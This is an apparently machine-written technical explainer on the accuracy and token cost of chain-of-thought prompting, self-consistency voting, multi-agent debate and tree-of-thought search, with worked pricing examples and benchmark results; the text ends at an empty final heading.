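# The cost and instability of prompt-based reasoning, and where chain-of-thought helps

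## Direct answers, chains of thought and the tasks they are tested on

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. When the text is a question, the continuation usually reads as an answer. Chain-of-thought prompting is a way of putting the question so that the model writes out its reasoning before its answer in the same reply. A reply without the reasoning is a direct answer. Earlier researchers had trained models to write intermediate steps, but work in 2022 showed that the right prompt could get a model to write them without further training. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, described the technique as the de facto method for getting models to reason.

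*Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newest flagship models from three leading developers now reason without being asked, and that users can no longer turn this off. For many smaller models, including ones that anyone can download and run, a chain-of-thought prompt still makes a large difference.

### Producing text one token at a time

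A model reads and writes in tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Hanada's lecture notes, *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), explain that a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens is enough to spell any text, including typos. Companies that sell access to models charge by the token.

Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model picks one token, appends it, and runs the model again on the slightly longer text, until the pick is a special end marker. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product, with each token conditional on everything before it:

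p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Chain-of-thought depends on the part after the bar. Once the model has written that six apples cost $18, that line is input for every later token, just as the question is. A wrong line also becomes input, and the model cannot delete it, only write a correction later.

How the software picks a token is a separate choice. The model's raw output is a score a for each token, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities using a setting, the temperature T:

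p(i) = exp(aᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ / T)

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. The higher-scoring token has a probability of 73% at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2, so a higher temperature gives more varied text. As T approaches 0, its probability approaches 100%. At temperature 0, also known as greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable token. In theory this gives the same reply to the same prompt every time, but in real systems the replies sometimes vary.

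### One question, asked two ways

A user can ask for a direct answer by adding a line such as "Give only the final answer, without any working", or for a chain of thought by adding the usual "Let's think step by step". Ariel and colleagues used both wordings.

Hanada put this problem to ChatGPT in February 2025. Five apples cost $15. Someone buys 6 apples and 2 oranges, pays $50 and gets $20 back. What does one orange cost? Told to answer without showing the reasoning, ChatGPT gave $5, which is wrong. Asked to explain the answer with the reasoning, it wrote out these steps:

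- One apple costs 15 / 5 = $3.
- Six apples cost 6 × 3 = $18.
- The whole purchase cost 50 − 20 = $30.
- The two oranges cost 30 − 18 = $12, so one orange costs $6.

That answer is correct, but one exchange is weak evidence that chain-of-thought helped, since the same model might have answered correctly without it on another try. Researchers instead test a model on a large set of questions both ways and calculate the CoT gain, which is accuracy with chain-of-thought minus accuracy with direct answers, in percentage points. A model that scores 45% directly and 60% with chain-of-thought has a CoT gain of 15 points.

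### Worked examples in the prompt

A few-shot prompt shows the model a few solved examples before the real question, and a zero-shot prompt shows none. Neither changes the model. Chain-of-thought prompting began in the few-shot form. Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* as an extension of few-shot prompting in which the model has to produce intermediate steps before its conclusion.

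Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote eight prompt examples by hand. One asks how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3. In the direct version of the prompt, the example's answer is only the number 11. In the chain-of-thought version, the answer also includes the steps that Roger started with 5 balls, 2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. The model follows this pattern and writes out steps for the new question. The team used the same eight examples for four of the five arithmetic benchmarks in the paper, and used greedy decoding.

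The best-known results are on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Switching from direct answers to chains of thought raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B, which has 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), from 17.9% to 56.9%. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, went from 15.6% to 46.9%. Developers have long since replaced both models, but these results set the expectations for later work.

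The gain from chain-of-thought prompting depended on model size and problem difficulty. It appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and often scored lower than when they answered directly. A 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, for example, fell from 4.0% to 2.4% on GSM8K. PaLM 540B scored 94.1% with both methods on one-step arithmetic problems, but chain-of-thought prompting raised its score on a set of multi-step problems from 42.2% to 94.7%.

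Wei and colleagues also tested simpler explanations for the improvement, using LaMDA, another Google model, which scored 6.5% on GSM8K when answering directly and 14.3% with chain-of-thought. To check whether extra tokens help whatever they contain, they had LaMDA write a row of dots before answering, and it scored 6.4%. To check whether the worked examples just help the model recall relevant knowledge, they placed the reasoning after the answer, and it scored 6.1%. Writing only an equation gave 5.4%, though equations did help on easier problems. So on GSM8K, at least for this model, both the content of the steps and their position before the answer mattered.

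Wei and colleagues also tested chain-of-thought on five benchmarks that they classed as commonsense reasoning, and concluded that it can help with those as well. The later dispute starts with this wider claim. The table shows these results alongside those for GSM8K.

| Benchmark | PaLM 540B, direct → chain-of-thought | CoT gain | GPT-3 175B, direct → chain-of-thought | CoT gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
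| GSM8K (for comparison) | 17.9 → 56.9 | +39.0 | 15.6 → 46.9 | +31.3 |
| Date Understanding | 49.0 → 65.3 | +16.3 | 43.8 → 52.1 | +8.3 |
| Sports Understanding | 80.5 → 95.4 | +14.9 | 69.6 → 82.4 | +12.8 |
| SayCan (planning a robot's actions) | 80.8 → 91.7 | +10.9 | 81.7 → 87.5 | +5.8 |
| StrategyQA | 68.6 → 77.8 | +9.2 | 65.9 → 65.4 | −0.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 78.1 → 79.9 | +1.8 | 79.5 → 73.5 | −6.0 |

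(For StrategyQA the running text of the paper gives PaLM 75.6%, against 77.8% in its full results.)

These results give some support to both sides of the later argument. On CommonsenseQA, the benchmark closest to everyday common sense, PaLM's score barely changed, as Wei and colleagues acknowledged, and GPT-3's fell. Date Understanding requires calendar arithmetic, so a gain there may be weak evidence about common sense. The gains on Sports Understanding, more than 12 points for both models, are harder to explain away because judging whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible takes two facts and a comparison but no calculation.

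### "Let's think step by step"

A few months later, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that the examples were not necessary. Its method calls the model twice. The first prompt is the question followed by "Let's think step by step", and the model writes its reasoning. The second prompt contains the question, that reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model completes. With text-davinci-002, the 2022 OpenAI model that Wei and colleagues had also used as GPT-3, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Eight worked examples still gave higher accuracy, at 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K.

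The exact wording of the prompt mattered a good deal. On MultiArith, "Let's think about this logically" gave 74.5% accuracy, "Let's think" gave 57.5%, and "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8%, about the same as using no phrase.

Kojima and colleagues found no gain on commonsense questions. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 68.8% with direct answers to 64.6% with chains of thought. Some of the chains that led to wrong answers look quite sensible. In response to a question about where a well-used toy car is likely to be, the model wrote that it would be in a child's room, that a child's room is in a house, and that the answer was therefore "house". The benchmark's correct answer is "child's room", which the model gave when it answered directly.

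The measured benefit of chain-of-thought on StrategyQA depended on the phrase used to extract the final answer. With one phrase, the direct score was 12.7% and the chain-of-thought score 54.8%, an apparent gain of 42 points. With the plainer phrase "The answer is", the scores were 54.3% and 52.3%, a loss of 2 points. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions, on which guessing scores about 50%, so the 12.7% presumably reflects replies in which the scoring program found no usable yes or no. The GSM8K scores hardly changed between the two phrases. Because the gain is measured against the direct score, a poor setup for direct answers can inflate it even when the reasoning doesn't help.

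Researchers soon developed methods that explore several lines of reasoning instead of one. Self-consistency samples several chains of thought independently and returns the most frequent answer. In tree-of-thought search, a model proposes partial solutions, scores them and expands the most promising ones. Developers train reasoning models to reason at length before answering, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs.

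### Symbolic and non-symbolic tasks

Results on commonsense tasks are uneven, so we need a better way to sort tasks than by name. Sprague and colleagues class a problem as symbolic if it maps onto a "natural, well agreed-upon" formal system, such as arithmetic or first-order logic. The problem 12 × 4 is symbolic, and so is a word problem like the one about oranges, because someone can translate it into equations that a calculator or other solver can solve without any information about oranges.

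Their example of a non-symbolic task is a CommonsenseQA question: where on a river could someone catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day? The answer is a waterfall. A logician could write this out in predicate logic, and a physicist could simulate it, but there is no standard way to do either, and most of the work would be deciding what to write down.

Sprague and colleagues treat the distinction as a spectrum. In the murder mysteries of MuSR, a benchmark of long stories, a formal rule identifies the murderer as whoever had motive, means and opportunity, but working out who had a motive takes common sense. Placing a benchmark on the spectrum takes judgement. Wei and colleagues classed Date Understanding as commonsense reasoning, while Kojima and colleagues moved it to logical reasoning because they judged that it needs less prior knowledge, which removes one of the larger gains from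 the commonsense category.

A handful of benchmarks come up again and again in this research:

- GSM8K: grade-school mathematics in the form of word problems.
- MATH: competition mathematics, often in a 500-problem selection, MATH-500.
- MMLU: multiple-choice exam questions across dozens of subjects, some mathematical and most not.
- BIG-Bench Hard: 27 tasks of logic and language, many of which need an algorithm, arithmetic or deduction.
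- CommonsenseQA: multiple-choice questions about the everyday world.
- StrategyQA: yes-or-no questions with unstated intermediate steps, such as whether a pear would sink in water, which turns on the density of a pear.
- HotpotQA: questions whose answers combine facts from several Wikipedia passages.
- Game of 24: a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24, as in 1 × 2 × 3 × 4.

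Whether written reasoning is worthwhile on tasks like these depends first on its cost. On one MATH-500 question that Ariel and colleagues reproduce, a model restricted to the bare answer used 12 tokens and got it wrong, while the same model with chain-of-thought used 218 and got it right. How many tokens and how much money and time do such replies take, and how much do methods that need dozens of them take? How much do accuracy and cost vary when someone runs the same method on the same questions again? And which tasks benefit from chain-of-thought, given that the gains on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA already differed in 2022?

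## The cost of longer answers and of voting over many of them

A token in the reply usually costs more than a token in the prompt. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, write the cost of a call as:

c = α₁ · (input tokens) + α₂ · (output tokens)

Here α₁ and α₂ are the two prices. As of late 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-range model, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. OpenAI has charged the same for GPT-6 Sol. Output tokens also cost five times as much as input tokens for Anthropic's cheapest and most expensive models.

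Output tokens cost more than input tokens largely because a model needs another pass for each token of its reply, whereas it can process all the tokens of a prompt together. Prices are also commercial decisions, so the ratio of output to input prices is only a rough guide to the difference in computing cost.

Writing one token at a time also makes long replies slow. At 50 tokens a second, a 12-token reply takes about a quarter of a second and a 218-token reply more than four seconds. For some models, Anthropic sells a fast mode that produces up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second at double the price. It also gives a 50% discount to customers who submit requests in batches and don't need the replies immediately.

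### The price of one chain of thought

A model answered the MATH-500 question from Ariel and colleagues in 12 tokens directly and in 218 with chain-of-thought. As an illustration, we can price both answers at Sonnet 5.5's rates, assuming a 100-token prompt, though the token counts come from a different model.

- Direct answer: 100 × $0.000002 + 12 × $0.00001 = $0.00032
- Chain-of-thought: 100 × $0.000002 + 218 × $0.00001 = $0.00238

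The second reply is 18 times as long, and the call costs 7.4 times as much. The difference is negligible for a handful of questions, but a million questions cost $2,380 instead of $320. The ratio shrinks when the prompt is long. With a 5,000-token document in the prompt, the input costs a cent per call either way, so the chain of thought adds only 20% to the total.

### Self-consistency

At any temperature above 0, a model that gets the same question twice will usually write two different chains of thought, and one may contain a mistake that the other avoids. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed to make use of this by taking a vote:

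1. Give the model a chain-of-thought prompt.
2. Sample several complete replies independently. The paper's main experiments used 40, at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7.
3. Extract the final answer from each reply, for instance the first number after "The answer is", and ignore the reasoning.
4. Return the most frequent answer.

If the extracted answers are a₁, …, aₘ, the method returns

argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

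where 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if reply i ended in answer a and 0 otherwise.

In one of the paper's examples, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. With greedy decoding, PaLM 540B subtracted 20 from 60, left out the last 15 miles and answered 40. One sampled chain calculated 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gives 25. Voting is meant to work because correct chains should reach the same answer even when their steps differ, while mistaken chains should tend to disagree.

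On GSM8K, PaLM 540B's accuracy rose from 56.5% with one greedy chain to 74.4% with a vote over 40 chains, and a later version of GPT-3 improved from 60.1% to 78.0%. Voting raised PaLM's accuracy by 6.3 points on StrategyQA but only 1.7 on CommonsenseQA.

Voting itself seems to improve accuracy, beyond the effect of sampling more replies. When Wang, Wei and colleagues sampled the same number of replies but kept the one the model had assigned the highest probability, accuracy improved much less than with voting. Weighting the votes by those probabilities, adjusted for length, made almost no difference (74.1% for PaLM on GSM8K, against 74.4% unweighted). The model assigned about the same probability to all its chains, so the probabilities did little to distinguish correct chains from incorrect ones.

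Forty chains cost about forty times as much as one. The table extends the earlier example to 1,000 questions and to Anthropic's other current models.

| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Direct answers | One chain each | Vote of 40 chains each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.02 | $0.12 | $4.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $0.32 | $2.38 | $95.20 |
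| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $0.64 | $4.76 | $190.40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $1.28 | $9.52 | $380.80 |

On these numbers, a vote over 40 Haiku chains costs the same as a single Opus chain, so a better model is worth considering as an alternative to voting. If a service charges for the prompt only once when it returns many replies, the cost of the Sonnet vote falls from $95.20 to $87.40. Model prices go out of date quickly, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page gives $10 and $50 as the price of the previous version.

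Running 40 chains raises the bill much more than the delay. No chain depends on another, so a provider can run them all at once, and the user waits only for the slowest. Wang, Wei and colleagues suggested starting with 5 or 10 chains, since the first few bring most of the gain.

### When a vote helps and when it hurts

Suppose that a question has two possible answers, and that each chain independently reaches the right one with probability p. A vote of five is right when at least three of the chains are:

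P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The 10 counts the ways to choose which three of the five chains are right, and the 5 counts the ways to choose four. For p = 0.6, the terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which add up to about 0.68. For p = 0.4, the same formula gives about 0.32. For any odd number of chains n, the general form is:

P = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

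If each chain has a 60% chance of being correct, a majority vote over 41 independent chains is correct about 90% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the vote is correct only about 10% of the time. As the number of chains grows, the vote's accuracy approaches 100% if each chain's chance is above 50%, and 0% if it is below.

So voting amplifies errors on questions that the model usually gets wrong, and a benchmark average can hide this. For example, suppose a single chain has a 90% chance of being right on half of a set of two-answer questions and a 30% chance on the other half. Single chains then average 60%. A vote of five averages about 58%, and a vote of thousands averages 50%, because it gets every question in the harder half wrong.

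Wang, Jain and colleagues observed the effect in real data. They selected questions on which the correct answer was not the most common one, and accuracy on those fell as they added samples. Selecting questions this way nearly guarantees that result, but the result still confirms that the loss exists. How much the loss matters to a user depends on how common such questions are, and voting raised overall accuracy on the paper's benchmarks.

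With more than two possible answers, the correct one no longer needs a majority. It only has to beat the most popular wrong answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the case of a model that is right only 30% of the time, which can still win the vote if its wrong answers are diverse. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, derive the exact condition. Let β be the probability of the correct answer and c the share of wrong replies that agree on the most popular wrong answer. The correct answer leads when:

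β > c / (1 + c)

The threshold is 50% if every wrong reply is the same (c = 1) and 20% if only a quarter of them coincide. Voting should therefore work well against arithmetic slips, which can produce almost any number, and badly against a misconception that most of the chains share. The toy car question from Kojima and colleagues may involve such a misconception. If most chains go from "child's room" to "house", as the published one did, extra votes make "house" more certain to win.

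Shared errors also explain why the gains level off. Across a benchmark, chains from one model tend to fail on the same questions. Nguyen and colleagues express this as an effective number of votes, n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)), where n is the number of chains and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. If ρ is 0.2, 40 chains are equivalent to about 4.5 independent votes, and adding more chains can't raise that number above 5.

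Voting also requires software to recognize when two answers are the same. This is easy for numbers, multiple-choice letters and yes or no, but two essays almost never match exactly. Two computer programs can differ in every line and still do the same thing, so Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, ran the programs on test inputs and compared their outputs.

### Stopping once the votes agree

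If nine of the first ten chains agree, the next thirty are very unlikely to change the result. After every sample, Aggarwal and colleagues' method, Adaptive-Consistency, uses the vote counts to calculate the probability that the leading answer really is more frequent than the runner-up, starting from the assumption that every split between the two is equally likely. Sampling stops when this probability passes 95%. After v unanimous votes the probability is 1 − (1/2)ᵛ⁺¹, which is 93.8% for three votes and 96.9% for four, so an easy question on which the first four chains agree takes four chains instead of 40.

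Over 17 datasets and three models, this cut the number of samples by a factor of 3.3 on average and lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 10.0 samples per question, and the weaker Vicuna-13B needed 21.7.

Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024) use an even simpler rule in *Escape Sky-high Cost*. They were responding to bills such as the roughly $2,000 it cost to run GPT-4 on the whole MATH benchmark with 64 samples per question. Their method draws samples in small windows, of 8 on MATH and 5 elsewhere, and stops as soon as all the answers in a window are the same. The samples within a window can run in parallel, so the user waits less than if the method checked after every sample. If the model gives an answer 90% of the time, all five samples in a window will give that answer with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. The probability falls to 8% for an answer it gives 60% of the time.

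| Model and benchmark | One greedy chain | Full vote | Average samples with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 87.7% | 89.3% | 8.0 of 40 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 83.7% | 87.2% | 9.3 of 40 |
| GPT-4, MATH | 50.4% | 60.3% | 42.4 of 64 |
| Llama-2 7B, GSM8K | 18.1% | 21.8% | 31.2 of 40 |
| Llama-2 7B, CommonsenseQA | 65.3% | 67.7% | 11.8 of 40 |
| Llama-2 7B, MATH | 5.1% | 7.7% | 62.5 of 64 |

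In all six cases, accuracy with early stopping was within 0.02 points of the full vote. Early stopping saved the least on hard mathematics, where voting helped GPT-4 most. On GSM8K, it cut GPT-4's samples by 80%, but the full vote had raised accuracy by only 1.6 points. Agreement among samples also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. On CommonsenseQA, Llama-2's votes settled after about 12 samples, and nearly a third of the answers were wrong.

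A more recent method needs only two samples on most questions. In *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples*, Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) ask the model for one ordinary chain of thought and one short program that computes the answer, and stop if the two answers agree. The two formats tend to fail in different ways. A written chain may contain an arithmetic error such as 53 − 35 = 8, while a program gets the arithmetic right but may divide where it should take a remainder. Agreement between them is therefore stronger evidence that the answer is correct than agreement between two similar chains.

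The experiments covered five models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks. Two samples were enough for 78.6% of questions, and the total number of samples fell by a factor of 9.3. More than 99% of the answers accepted after an agreement were either correct or on questions that the full vote would also have got wrong. All five benchmarks consist mainly of numerical problems, and it is hard to see how a program could answer a commonsense question, such as where a toy car is likely to be.

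*Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) reviews several other rules. Some use the model's confidence in each chain, and others share one budget across a set of questions so that uncertain questions get more samples.

### Comparing methods on an equal budget

Voting is the simplest of many methods that call a model repeatedly. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, then answer again after receiving one another's answers. In Reflexion, a model generates a critique of its failed attempt before trying again. If such a method makes 18 calls and beats a single chain of thought, the improvement could come from the method or from the extra calls. An equal-budget comparison separates the two by giving every method the same number of tokens or calls.

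Wang, Jain and colleagues ran such a comparison with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three open-weight models. They drew 100 random questions from each of five datasets: GSM8K, MATH, CommonsenseQA, HotpotQA and TheoremQA, a set of university-level problems. Each method could use up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. Self-consistency sampled 20 independent chains. Debate used six agents for three rounds, or 18 calls. Reflexion made up to ten attempts, with nine reflections between them.

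Self-consistency generally beat both on four of the datasets and roughly matched them on HotpotQA. Reflexion did worst. It depends on knowing when an attempt has failed, and the models were poor judges of their own answers. The main exception was tree-of-thought search, which clearly beat self-consistency on the Game of 24 when the model was GPT-4.

The comparison also covered three other prompting methods: plan-and-solve, which has the model make a plan first; least-to-most, which has it break the question into smaller ones; and progressive hints, which feeds its earlier answers back to it. Ordinary chain-of-thought with voting did better than these in most cases, but plan-and-solve with voting did better on HotpotQA. With 100 questions per dataset, a score near 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so small differences between methods could be due to chance. The evidence for voting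 is that it repeatedly did well across models and datasets.

Debate probably fell behind because its agents stopped being independent. In the first round they haven't read one another's answers, so debate with six agents is identical to self-consistency with six samples. From the second round on, each agent's answer depends on what the others wrote. Wang, Jain and colleagues measured the diversity of the answers by their entropy, which is zero when all the agents agree and highest when they all differ. Entropy fell with every round. An agent that copies another adds a vote without adding evidence, and the group can settle on a wrong answer. Entropy would also fall if the agents were persuading one another of the truth, but accuracy improved noticeably less after the first round than it did with the same number of independent samples.

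Comparisons also depend on whether the budget is counted in calls or tokens. The same paper describes a method that produces four responses in every call. It seemed to beat self-consistency for the same number of calls, but never for the same number of tokens. Counting total tokens can also mislead, because it treats tokens the model reads as equal to tokens it writes. That was fair for GPT-3.5 in August 2023, when both cost $0.002 per thousand. When written tokens cost five times as much as read ones, it overstates the cost of debate, in which agents spend many of their tokens rereading each other's responses.

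Developers have since replaced all the models in that study, but newer comparisons have found similar results. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compares three small models debating for three rounds with a vote over nine independent samples. Debate beat a single agent by 3.3 points on GSM8K and 6.6 on MMLU, and the agents changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. But debate had no advantage over the vote. The two methods generated almost the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many when input is included, and took 1.6 times as long. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens and repeated input isn't discounted, debate costs between 1.5 and 3.4 times as much as the vote, depending on the length of the questions.

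The largest of these comparisons, by Nguyen and colleagues in October 2026, covers five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, four benchmarks and 980 combinations of group size and token limit. Self-consistency matched or beat debate in 93% of the combinations. It was better by a statistically significant margin in 57%, and debate was in 0.5%, with no clear difference in the rest.

Voting's lead over debate depended on how tight the token limit was. Each agent had a fixed number of tokens for reading and writing together, so the messages it read left less room for its own reasoning. If six agents debate and each message has 200 tokens, every agent has to read 1,000 tokens from the other five. A limit of 1,200 tokens then leaves at most 200 for its own reasoning, and at that limit voting led by 42 points. At 6,000 tokens the lead was under 1 point. Debate might therefore do better under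 other rules, and Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wunderlich and colleagues that found debate ahead of voting when each agent had its own allowance.

A single longer answer sometimes uses tokens better than debate between agents. In *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanic and Fortuna, 2026), a Qwen model working alone, told to try several approaches and check its work, scored 66.7% on the MMLU-Hard benchmark with 619 tokens. Debate scored 60.7% with 17,401 tokens. On GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic problems, the longer answer scored 43.5% and debate scored 58.8%. But when the agents revised their own answers without reading anyone else's, they scored 61.0% with less than a third of debate's tokens.

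## How tree-of-thought search works and what it costs

The main case in which Wang, Jain and colleagues found that a method beat self-consistency on an equal budget was tree-of-thought search on the Game of 24. One bad move there can rule out every solution. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, for example, adding 4 and 9 leaves 10, 13 and 13, which can't make 24. A chain of thought that starts this way has usually failed after one line, but the model keeps writing until it reaches an answer. Self-consistency then starts a new chain, which may open with the same mistake.

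Tree-of-thought search checks its partial solutions after every step, drops those that look hopeless and continues from the rest. Yao and colleagues introduced it in *Tree of Thoughts* (2023). An ordinary program runs the search and calls the language model to propose steps and judge partial solutions.

### The parts of the method

Anyone who applies the method to a new kind of problem has to decide four things:

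- How to split the problem into steps. A step has to be small enough that the model can think of several good versions, and large enough that the evaluator can tell whether it helps. In the Game of 24, a step is one operation on two numbers. In a crossword, it is the answer to one clue.
- How to propose next steps. The model can list several options in one reply, which avoids duplicates when the options are short. For longer steps, such as paragraphs, independent samples give more variety.
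- How to score partial solutions. The evaluator is usually the same model with a different prompt. It can rate each partial solution separately, or look at several together and vote for the best.
- In what order to search. Yao and colleagues used breadth-first search for some tasks and depth-first search for others.

Breadth-first search extends several partial solutions at once. After each step, it keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones and discards the rest. Depth-first search follows one partial solution until it reaches an answer or the score falls below a threshold, then returns to an earlier point and tries another option. It can stop at the first answer it finds, whereas the standard breadth-first version works through every step. Yao and colleagues used depth-first search for small crosswords, in which one wrong word can block several others.

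A tree can also be very small. In one task from "Tree of Thoughts", the model has to write four paragraphs, each ending with a different given sentence. It writes five plans and votes five times on which is best, then writes five passages from the winning plan and votes five times on those, for a total of 20 calls.

### One puzzle and about 235 calls

The official code, Princeton NLP's *tree of thoughts llm*, uses breadth-first search for the Game of 24. It keeps five partial solutions after each step and scores every candidate three times. With the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, a search could go like this:

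1. The model lists possible first moves and the numbers that each would leave. One is 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Another is 13 − 10 = 3, which leaves 3, 4 and 9. The bad move 4 + 9 = 13 is probably on the list too.
2. For each move, the evaluator sees only the remaining numbers. It tries a few combinations and then writes whether they can reach 24, using the word "sure", "likely" or "impossible". It does this three times.
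3. The program turns the three verdicts into a score and keeps the five best moves.
4. The model proposes a second move for each of the five. From 4, 4 and 10, it can subtract 4 from 10, which leaves 4 and 6. From 3, 4 and 9, it can subtract 3 from 9, which also leaves 4 and 6. The program again scores all the candidates and keeps five.
5. The third move is 4 × 6 = 24.
6. The model writes the moves as one expression, (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24. The evaluator judges the finished expressions, and the program returns the one with the highest score.

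Hugging Face's *Understanding and Implementing the Tree of Thoughts Paradigm* (2025), a tutorial that reuses the original prompts, gives the scoring rule. The score of a partial solution s is the sum of the points for its three verdicts:

V(s) = w(verdict 1) + w(verdict 2) + w(verdict 3)

A "sure" verdict is worth 20 points, "likely" 1 and "impossible" 0.001. Three verdicts can therefore total at most 60 points, and one "sure" outweighs three "likely" verdicts. The tutorial describes these weights as ad hoc.

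The number of calls depends on how many moves the model proposes. The table assumes eight moves per partial solution in the first two steps, the setting *Framework of Thoughts* (Fricke, Malberg and Groh, 2026) used for its version of the original search. It assumes four in the third step, when only two numbers remain.

| Step | Calls to propose | Candidates | Calls to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move | 1 | 8 | 24 |
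| Second move | 5 | 40 | 120 |
| Third move | 5 | 20 | 60 |
| Final expression | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 16 | 73 | 219 |

That makes 235 calls for one puzzle, 93% of them for scoring. If the service can return three replies to one prompt, the program needs only 89 requests. A user still waits longer than for a vote, because the search has to score one step before it can propose the next. Even if the calls in each round run in parallel, the program needs eight rounds in sequence, four to propose and four to score.

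The tutorial also shows a complete search by GPT-4 on an easy puzzle (1, 1, 1 and 8). The model proposed 7, 23 and 17 candidates in the first three steps, which took 11 calls, and scoring them took another 141. Much of this work was wasted because the program keeps five candidates after each step, whatever their scores. After the first step, the evaluator gave only two candidates any chance, so the program also kept three that had each been rated impossible three times. Those three produced 12 of the 23 candidates in the next step.

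The evaluator also made odd mistakes. In the third step, two candidates from the same partial solution left only the number 6. All three verdicts on one were "impossible", which is right because the target is 24, but two of the three verdicts on the other were "sure". The search still found the answer, (1 + 1 + 1) × 8, because the correct candidates scored higher.

### What the search solved and what it cost

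Yao and colleagues tested the method on 100 fairly hard puzzles, numbers 901 to 1,000 in a list of 1,362 ordered from easy to hard. GPT-4 solved 4% of them with chain-of-thought and 74% with tree search, which cost $0.74 per puzzle. When Princeton NLP ran the search again, it solved 69%.

A single chain is a weak baseline for a method that makes hundreds of calls, so Yao and colleagues also sampled 100 chains per puzzle and counted the puzzle as solved if any chain was right. The success rate was 49%, at $0.47 per puzzle. Scoring this way requires picking out a correct chain, which nobody could do on most questions without already knowing the answer. It is fairly realistic here because a calculator can check whether an expression makes 24.

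Dividing cost by success rate gives about $1.00 per solved puzzle for the search and $0.96 for the 100 chains. The search solved puzzles that 100 attempts had missed, but it did not make solutions cheaper. At $0.47 per hundred chains, the price of one search buys about 157, and the extra chains would have narrowed the gap in success rate somewhat.

The bill also gives an idea of where the tokens go. Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari (2026), in *Caterpillar of Thoughts*, put the search at 19,200 tokens per puzzle, input and output together. GPT-4 cost 3 cents per thousand input tokens and 6 cents per thousand output tokens in 2023. A total of $0.74 then implies about 13,700 input tokens and 5,500 output tokens:

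13.7 × $0.03 + 5.5 × $0.06 = $0.74

The number of input tokens is so high because every call repeats the instructions and worked examples. At the late-2026 price of Claude Sonnet 5.5, the same tokens would cost about 8 cents, a little less than the vote over 40 longer chains in the earlier pricing example.

The Game of 24 suits tree search unusually well. It has three short steps, a bad step often makes 24 unreachable, and the evaluator can test a partial solution by trying out sums. The puzzle also doesn't require a language model. Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair gives at most six results, so there are at most 36 possible first moves, then 18, then 6. A simple program can try all of these sequences, at most 3,888, in a fraction of a second.

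Yao and colleagues found much smaller gains on more ordinary questions. Tree search raised GPT-4's accuracy from 86% to 90% on GSM8K and from 82% to 83% on StrategyQA. A grade-school word problem usually has one natural order of steps, which leaves little to search. Tree search also used 5 to 100 times as many tokens as chain-of-thought, depending on the task. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, roughly estimated that chain-of-thought makes a model about 10 times as expensive to run and tree search about 100 times. By that estimate, which falls within Yao and colleagues' range, a search costs about as much as ten chains. A gain of 1 point on StrategyQA isn't worth that expense, and even 4 points on GSM8K may not be.

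### Weaker models and bad evaluators

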